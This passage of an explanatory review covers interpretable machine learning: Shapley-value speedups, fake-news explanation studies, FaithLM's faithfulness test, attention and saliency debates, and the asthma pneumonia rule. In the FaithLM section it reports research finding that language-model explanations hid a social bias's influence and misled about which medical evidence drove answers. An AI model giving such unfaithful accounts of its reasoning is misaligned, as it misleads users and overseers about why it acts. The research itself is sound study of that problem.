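The assistant combined four classifiers, which together classified 73.65% of test stories correctly. Mohseni and colleagues arranged the queue so that the assistant made one mistake in every four stories, whichever version a participant used.

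True stories made up 68.4% of what people shared without an assistant and 75.05% of what they shared with the fully explained one, a difference of borderline significance (p = 0.050). The fully explained assistant did not significantly outperform the one without explanations, so the study gives no good evidence that the explanations themselves improved people's choices.

Explanations did not significantly improve people's predictions of the assistant's verdicts either. Near the end, participants guessed its verdict on four stories. Those who had seen both kinds of explanation were right 62.20% of the time and those who had seen only the keyword heatmap 54.65%, but neither group differed significantly from people who had seen no explanations. In written comments, 63.5% of the heatmap group mentioned that keywords were important to the assistant's verdicts, compared with 17.9% of the group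 without explanations. People could apparently learn what kind of evidence the assistant used without being able to predict its verdicts.

The explanations most clearly affected participants' trust in the assistant. Participants estimated its accuracy at 53.05% without explanations, 58.70% with article and source scores, and 45.55% with the keyword heatmap. They agreed with it about 70% of the time, except in the heatmap group, where they agreed 51% of the time.

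Mohseni and colleagues conclude that explanations helped people avoid overtrusting the assistant once they saw that its reasoning was poor. The results support this only loosely. The assistant was right three times out of four, which people without explanations already underestimated, and the heatmap made estimates less accurate still. The agreement rate also counted only stories for which a participant had opened the assistant's prediction, so it may have dropped partly because people consulted the assistant less. It is reasonable to lose confidence in a detector that judges news by single words, but this study did not show that doing so led to better decisions.

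### The cost of Shapley values

Explaining every prediction of a busy system also takes computing time, particularly with Shapley values, a popular form of attribution. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Here the features are the team and the prediction is the winnings. A feature's value is the average change it makes when it joins each possible group of the others:

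$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{S \subseteq U\setminus\{i\}} \binom{M-1}{|S|}^{-1}\left[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\right]$$

*U* is the set of all *M* features, *S* is a group of features without *i*, and *f*(*S*) is the prediction when only the features in *S* keep their real values. The other features usually take their average values. The fraction and the binomial coefficient give every group size equal weight.

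Suppose a loan model uses only income and age. It predicts a 0.4 chance of repayment with both at their averages, 0.7 with the applicant's real income, 0.5 with her real age and 0.9 with both. Income adds 0.3 on its own and 0.4 once her age is included, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.35. Age adds 0.1 on its own and 0.2 once her income is included, so its value is 0.15. The two values add up to the full rise from 0.4 to 0.9.

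Two features form four groups, including the empty one, and each additional feature doubles the number. An exact calculation for *M* features therefore takes 2<sup>*M*</sup> model evaluations, or 8,192 for 13 features. A bankruptcy dataset that Hu's group used has 96 features and would require about 8 × 10<sup>28</sup> evaluations, more than any computer could finish.

*Efficient XAI Techniques* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) divides methods for speeding up explanations into two kinds. Non-amortized methods still compute each explanation separately, but faster. Amortized methods train one network to produce explanations, each in a single pass. The group developed a method of each kind.

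SHEAR, which Wang, Chuang and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Accelerating Shapley Explanation via Contributive Cooperator Selection*, is non-amortized. It starts from the fact that if two features do not interact, income contributes the same amount whether or not age is known, and the calculation can ignore groups that differ only in age. SHEAR estimates the strength of each interaction from the model's second derivative:

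$$\eta_{ij} \propto |x_i-\bar{x}_i|\,\left|\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}\right|\,|x_j-\bar{x}_j|$$

The bars mark average values. For each feature, SHEAR keeps only the few partners with the highest η and evaluates every group of those partners with and without the feature. Three partners form eight groups, so each feature takes 16 runs. Thirteen features then need 208 runs instead of 8,192, plus the work of computing the derivatives. SHEAR switches on random subsets of the remaining features instead of leaving them all at their averages, and pairs each subset with its complement to balance the errors.

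On three datasets about income, credit and online advertising, SHEAR came closer to the exact values than five other estimators given the same number of model runs. Its explanation of one income prediction showed that being male had pushed the prediction up, which Wang and colleagues identify as gender bias. SHEAR needs derivatives, so it does not suit models such as decision trees.

*CoRTX* (Chuang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is an amortized method designed to avoid the most computationally demanding part of earlier explainer networks, which learn from large numbers of precomputed Shapley values. CoRTX makes many copies of an input with random features set to their averages and picks the copy whose prediction is closest to the original's. It trains a network to represent the input and that copy similarly, and other inputs differently. A final layer then learns to turn these representations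 into attributions, using computed Shapley values for only a small share of the examples.

The method assumes that a copy with nearly the same prediction has nearly the same explanation. Chuang and colleagues prove an upper limit on how much the two explanations can differ, but the limit stays above zero even when the predictions are identical, because a model can reach the same prediction for different reasons.

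The survey compares both methods with SHAP, the standard estimator, on census data with 13 features. It measures error as the distance from the exact Shapley values.

| Method | Error | Seconds per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, 4,000 permutations | 0.0021 | 0.9869 |
| SHEAR | 0.0019 | 0.0141 |
| CoRTX | 0.007 | 0.00015 |

SHEAR was 70 times as fast as SHAP and slightly more accurate. CoRTX was about 94 times as fast as SHEAR, not counting the time to train it, but its error was almost four times as large. For small images, Chuang and colleagues trained CoRTX with only 5% of the Shapley values and tested it by removing or keeping the pixels it ranked highest. CoRTX came first on two of the four measures, and FastSHAP, an earlier explainer network, on the other two.

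Even exact Shapley values come from running the model on artificial inputs that mix real and average feature values, so a fast and accurate estimate can still contain artifacts.

### Testing an explanation written in words

A language model's fluent explanation of its answer may have little to do with how the model reached that answer. The usual fidelity test is to delete whatever the explanation identifies as important, but this often fails here because the explanation may cite a fact that isn't in the question. FaithLM instead tests fidelity by contradicting the explanation. Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2024) posted the first version in February 2024, and a revised version appeared at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, in March 2026.

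The 2024 version illustrates the test with a question about whether the positive poles of two magnets attract. The model answers no, and the explanation is that like poles repel. A second language model writes the opposite statement, that like poles attract, and the researchers put it in front of the question. The model now answers yes. They take the change as a sign that the explanation was faithful. The score is

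$$S = f(X) - f(X \mid \neg E)$$

where *f* is the model's output for question *X*, and ¬*E* is the contradicted explanation. The reported results give the share of answers that flip.

*FaithLM* (2024) also uses the score to improve explanations. GPT-3.5 or Claude 2 writes an explanation of another model's answer, receives the explanation's score and writes a new one. This repeats until the answer changes, for up to 20 rounds. The models being explained were Vicuna-7B and Phi-2, both small and from 2023. On medical exam questions, the final explanations scored 0.9565, compared with 0.6956 for explanations from a single request and 0.4715 for step-by-step reasoning used as the explanation.

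That comparison favours FaithLM, because it keeps rewriting its explanations until they pass the test used for scoring, while the other methods get no such feedback. Passing the test also shows only that contradicting an explanation can change the model's answer, not that the model relied on the explanation originally. A model that had memorised the answer about magnets might still change it when told that like poles attract, because it follows what the prompt says.

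Chuang, Wang and colleagues (2026) add a theoretical analysis to the published *FaithLM* to support using the score as a measure of faithfulness. They also report that its explanations agree better with human rationales than those from strong alternatives do. However, this agreement is evidence of persuasibility rather than faithfulness, because a model need not reason as people do.

FaithLM's test, which contradicts what an explanation states, also cannot reveal what the explanation leaves out. An explanation that cites one genuine reason and omits a prejudice could pass. Yang and colleagues had raised this problem of completeness in 2019. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) address it in *Walk the Talk?* by comparing the concepts that an explanation implies were influential with those that actually influenced the answer. On a task designed to reveal social bias, they found explanations that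 hid the bias's influence on the answer. On medical questions, some explanations were misleading about which evidence had affected the model's decision.

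## How has the work been cited, used and criticised?

Crossref, a registry that counts citations between scholarly publications, listed 974 citations of *Techniques for Interpretable Machine Learning* in April 2026. That is a small share of the citations to Hu's work, which the speaker biography in HFUT's lecture notice puts at more than 40,000 across more than 200 papers. The biography highlights AutoKeras, a recommendation algorithm called NCF (neural collaborative filtering), and anomaly-detection software used in products by NVIDIA, General Electric, Trane and Apple, but doesn't mention his work on explanation.

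### What later authors took from the article

In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Puiutta and Veith (2020) rely heavily on the article. Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error, rewarding good outcomes. Puiutta and Veith sort explanation methods for such programs by the article's two distinctions and reproduce its diagram of the three lines of research. They also cite it for the trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, and for the claim that explanations help people trust a model or its predictions.

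Puiutta and Veith drop some of the article's caution when they summarise it. Du and colleagues write that an intrinsically interpretable model *may* lose some accuracy, whereas Puiutta and Veith write that its performance suffers. They also describe a different problem with post-hoc explanations. Du and colleagues write that these explanations are only approximate, while Puiutta and Veith write that it is difficult to get simple and satisfying ones.

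The categories were also hard to apply. Puiutta and Veith classify three methods as intrinsic and 12 as post-hoc, and list three of the post-hoc methods as both global and local. One of the intrinsic methods, PIRL, trains a neural network to drive a simulated racing car, then searches for a readable program that drives in a similar way. Du and colleagues would also call PIRL intrinsic, because it is a form of mimic learning. Yet Puiutta and Veith give surrogate models, which also imitate a trained model, as an example of post-hoc explanation.

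The article is a convenient summary to cite for the taxonomy but did not originate it. Du and colleagues cite an earlier source for the distinction between intrinsic and post-hoc interpretability. *Interpretable Machine Learning for Discovery* (2023) uses the same distinction and credits such categorizations to Christoph Molnar, Zachary Lipton and others.

The claim about trust is open to dispute. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Machine Learning: Fundamental Principles and 10 Grand Challenges*, argue that a readable model only lets people decide whether to trust it, and they may decide not to. A fake-news experiment by Hu's group supports this view, since a keyword heatmap lowered people's trust in the assistant.

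Rudin and colleagues also complain that some taxonomies miss large parts of the field, and that much of the literature confuses interpretable models with explanations of opaque ones. They are criticising the literature in general, but both complaints apply to the article, which uses "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms and barely covers unsupervised learning, which looks for structure in data without labelled answers.

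### A similar taxonomy with criteria

Murdoch, Singh and colleagues published a similar scheme in *Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning* in October 2019, two months before the article appeared. Their "model-based" and "post hoc" methods correspond to the article's intrinsic and post-hoc ones, and their "dataset-level" and "prediction-level" explanations to its global and local ones. But Du and colleagues define an explanation as a description of a model's behaviour, while Murdoch and colleagues aim to use a model to learn about relationships in the data, so for them an explanation can fail because the model itself is wrong.

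They propose three criteria. Predictive accuracy is how well the model captures the relationships in the data. Descriptive accuracy is how well the explanation captures what the model has learned, which is close to faithfulness. Relevancy is whether the explanation gives a particular audience insight into its problem. A doctor diagnosing one patient needs different information from an engineer checking whether an image classifier discriminates by race.

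These criteria, unlike the article's categories alone, offer some help in choosing a method. Someone auditing a model for fairness, for example, may put descriptive accuracy first. But defining descriptive accuracy does not provide a way to measure it, so the definition does not solve the faithfulness problem, which Du and colleagues call open.

Murdoch and colleagues also require explanations to be stable, meaning that reasonable changes to the data or the model should not overturn them. They illustrate this with a lawsuit over Harvard admissions. The university's research office fitted a logistic regression, a kind of linear model, in which being Asian and not from a low-income family had a statistically significant negative association with admission (a weight of −0.418). An expert report supporting Harvard added other variables, and the effect of race was no longer significant. Du and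 colleagues warn that a linear model's weights depend on the scale of its features. The Harvard case shows that they also depend on which other features the model includes.

### Do readable models have to be less accurate?

Rudin and colleagues find no scientific evidence of a general trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. They write that most methods predict about equally well when each feature is meaningful in itself, as in a medical record or a loan application. Many different models may then have nearly the lowest possible error, and some of them are likely to be simple. They also argue that readable models make errors in the data easier to find, and that fixing those errors improves accuracy.

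One of the article's own references supports them. Du and colleagues cite Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, for the asthma rule, but the same study also compares readable and opaque models. Its readable model, called GA2M, adds up separate contributions to a patient's risk:

$$\text{risk score} = b + \sum_{k} c_k(x_k) + \sum_{(k,m) \in P} h_{km}(x_k, x_m)$$

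Here *b* is a baseline, each *c<sub>k</sub>* is a curve for one feature, such as age, and each *h<sub>km</sub>* is a heatmap for a pair of features. The set *P* contains only the most useful pairs. A doctor can look at any curve and see how the risk changes with that feature. A plain generalized additive model (GAM) has the curves but not the heatmaps.

The table gives each model's AUC, the probability that the model ranks a random patient who had the outcome above a random patient who did not. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

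| Outcome | Logistic regression | GAM | GA2M | Random forests | LogitBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death from pneumonia | 0.8432 | 0.8542 | 0.8576 | 0.8460 | 0.8493 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.7523 | 0.7795 | 0.7833 | 0.7671 | 0.7835 |

The opaque models here are random forests and LogitBoost, which combine many decision trees. GA2M beat both on pneumonia and practically tied with LogitBoost on readmission. The table does not include the neural networks from an earlier study of the same pneumonia data. Those networks had outperformed logistic regression by about 0.02, so GA2M roughly matched them.

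The dispute is partly about what counts as readable. The pneumonia model has 56 terms, but the readmission model has 4,456. Caruana and colleagues explain the larger model by showing the six most important terms for each of three patients. Rudin and colleagues concede that making a model sparse almost always reduces its accuracy somewhat, especially if it becomes very small, and that neural networks have an advantage on images, sound and text. But they maintain that networks with interpretable structures can match opaque ones.

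Du and colleagues' "may sacrifice" claim is therefore defensible for very small models, but it is a poor starting assumption for their own mortgage example, which uses features such as income and credit history. With data like these, a bank should first check whether a readable model predicts as well, which the article never suggests.

### Does attention show what a model relies on?

Du and colleagues write that attention weights can show people which parts of an image a captioning model attends to as it produces each word. Jain and Wallace (2019) had challenged such uses of attention in *Attention is not Explanation* ten months before Du and colleagues' article appeared, but the article's discussion of attention does not mention them.

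Jain and Wallace tested recurrent networks with attention on a range of language tasks. They found that the attention weights often did not correlate with gradient-based measures of each word's importance, and that very different sets of weights could leave the prediction almost unchanged. In a simplified example, a model scores three words 2, 2 and 0 for "positive" and averages the scores using its attention weights. Weights of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give 1.8, and so do weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, although the first set suggests that the model relied mainly on the first word and the second set suggests the second word.

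In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) accept Jain and Wallace's evidence on correlation but not their argument from alternative weights, because Jain and Wallace changed the weights separately for each text without showing that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argue that attention can provide an explanation, even if it is not the only one.

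They first checked whether the networks needed attention. On two sets of news articles, giving every word equal weight lowered the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, by less than 0.01. Attention could explain little there, so they dropped both datasets.

They then trained an adversary, a second LSTM that had to reproduce the first one's predictions with attention weights as different as possible. To compare the two sets of weights, they used each set in a simpler network that processes each word without its context. If the weights identify important words, they should help this network too. The table gives the simpler network's F1 scores on two sets of hospital records and two of film reviews.

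| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST reviews | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original LSTM's weights beat equal weights on every dataset, so they carry information about which words matter. The adversary's weights did much worse on three datasets but just as well on the anaemia dataset, so an alternative explanation remains possible there, at least.

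Researchers still use attention as partial evidence. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) describes a model that applies attention to the sentences of a legal case. To test the explanations, the researchers remove the sentences with the most attention and check whether the prediction changes.

The need for such a test is a problem for the article's taxonomy. Du and colleagues classify attention as intrinsic and say that intrinsically interpretable models provide undistorted explanations. That is true of a small decision tree, whose branches are the whole computation. But attention weights are only one step in an otherwise opaque network, so they need a faithfulness test as much as any post-hoc explanation does.

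### Does an attribution show what drives a prediction?

According to the article, local explanations help "uncover the causal relations" between an input and the model's prediction. This matters because attribution dominates much of the field. *EIS IV A Spotlight on Feature Attribution Saliency*, an essay on the AI Alignment Forum, notes that some people use "explainability" almost as a synonym for attribution.

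*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) proposes that, at a minimum, an explanation should change when the network's weights are replaced with random numbers, because the weights contain what the network has learned. The test randomises the weights all at once, cumulatively from layer to layer, or in only one layer at a time, then compares the new saliency maps with the originals.

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reports that plain gradients pass the test because their maps change greatly when the model changes. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, produces nearly the same map even after the whole model has changed. The textbook concludes that it is essentially an edge detector. Du and colleagues include this method in their survey and warn that back-propagation methods can be noisy. However, a map can also look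 clean and reveal very little about the model.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) disputes the earlier rejection of guided backpropagation. Its experiments show that the original test's results depend on the images used. The researchers therefore built tasks in which each image contains two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and only one determines the correct label. On these tasks, both plain gradients and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object and produced different maps for trained and random models. So the original test is not enough to reject guided backpropagation. Passing the new test does not establish faithfulness either, because nobody knows what the correct map for an ordinary photograph is.

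Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) make a more general objection in *Impossibility theorems for feature attribution*. They prove that, for models as flexible as neural networks, attribution methods that are both complete and linear can do no better than random guessing at some questions about how the model behaves. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a reference prediction, and linear if its scores for a sum of two models equal the sum of its scores for each model. Shapley values and integrated gradients have both properties.

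In a mortgage example, two banks' models both give an applicant a 0.5 chance of approval at a reference income of $40,000 and 0.7 at her actual income of $60,000. Because income is the only input, a complete method must give it a score of +0.2 in both cases. But at $70,000 the first model's prediction rises to 0.8, while the second's falls to 0.6, so she cannot tell from the score whether earning more would help.

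The theorem limits the group's later work on Shapley values. SHEAR and CoRTX compute these values faster, but even exact values could not answer the applicant's question. Attributions can still be useful, however. The score of +0.2 correctly describes the difference between two predictions, but it is misleading when somebody uses it to predict what the model would do with a different income.

Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that a simple brute-force method, running the model on many inputs, can do better. For the applicant, that means trying other incomes and seeing the results. In their advice on contrastive explanations, Du and colleagues similarly suggest searching for a changed application that the model would accept, which can answer her question. They also recommend comparing the attributions of the two applications, but that may not answer it.

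### The asthma rule

Du and colleagues present the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia as an example of knowledge discovery, and write that it "turns out to be true". Caruana and colleagues call the rule dangerous.

The rule that pneumonia patients with asthma were at lower risk came from a project in the mid-1990s, not from the GA2M model of 2015. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were at high risk, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others as outpatients. Patients with asthma did better in the data only because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Without hospital care, their risk was much higher than average. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to admit would have sent home the patients who most needed treatment.

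The most accurate models in the project were neural networks, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset compared with 0.77 for logistic regression, but the researchers chose logistic regression. They assumed the networks had also learned the asthma pattern, which they could have corrected, but they were more worried about similar patterns nobody had noticed. Pregnant women, for instance, might also have received more aggressive treatment, and a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

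That worry later proved justified when GA2M, trained on the records of 9,847 patients and tested on another 4,352, learned the asthma pattern again and also scored chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain as lowering the risk. Caruana and colleagues suspect the cause is again earlier and more aggressive care. According to the abstract of a 2017 talk, *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the researchers recognised these further problems only when they saw the readable model. An expert can correct such a pattern by redrawing its curve or setting it to zero.

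Du and colleagues could fairly reply that the model did, in a sense, lead to discoveries. The asthma rule revealed how hospitals treated their patients. The heart-rate curve was oddly flat between 40 and 120 beats a minute, which revealed a record-keeping practice: the hospitals had considered all rates in that range normal and entered them as zero, so the data contained none.

But these are facts about the data rather than about pneumonia, and interpreting them required medical knowledge. Caruana and colleagues stress that their model is not causal. The asthma rule better illustrates the article's other two uses for explanations, validating and debugging a model. Murdoch and colleagues present it as an error that researchers caught because they could read the model.

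### How well do the categories fit mechanistic interpretability?

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out the computations inside a trained network. Their work is post-hoc under the article's first distinction, because it starts from a trained model. The distinction between global and local explanations fits less well, because these researchers often want to explain one kind of behaviour across many inputs.

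*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026), for example, investigates why a language model sometimes uses a word it was told not to use. The study compares attention inside the model in successes and failures. In the cases where most failures occurred, the forbidden word received an average of 0.011 of the attention in failures and 0.012 in successes, and the words "Do not" received 0.006 in both, so attention did not explain the difference. The study also cautions that attention weights show how a model routes information, not directly what it uses. It examines neither a single prediction nor the whole model, and it uses attention, which the article classifies as intrinsic, as evidence in a post-hoc investigation.

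A larger gap is that the article has no category for methods that explain the steps of a network's computation. Its global methods for deep networks identify what a unit responds to, and its local methods score the parts of an input. Neither shows how the units in one layer combine to produce the activity of the next. REAT comes closest because it traces each word's contribution through the network's gates, but it still produces one score per word.

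Explaining a network unit by unit is also difficult when a unit responds to several things. Du and colleagues report that units in every layer do this, especially in the higher layers. They interpret it as a sign that the higher layers ignore irrelevant differences, such as colour and pose. Anyone tracing a computation therefore cannot assume that each unit corresponds to one concept. Rudin and colleagues devote two of their ten challenges to separating the concepts inside a network, one for concepts specified in advance and one for concepts that researchers have to discover.
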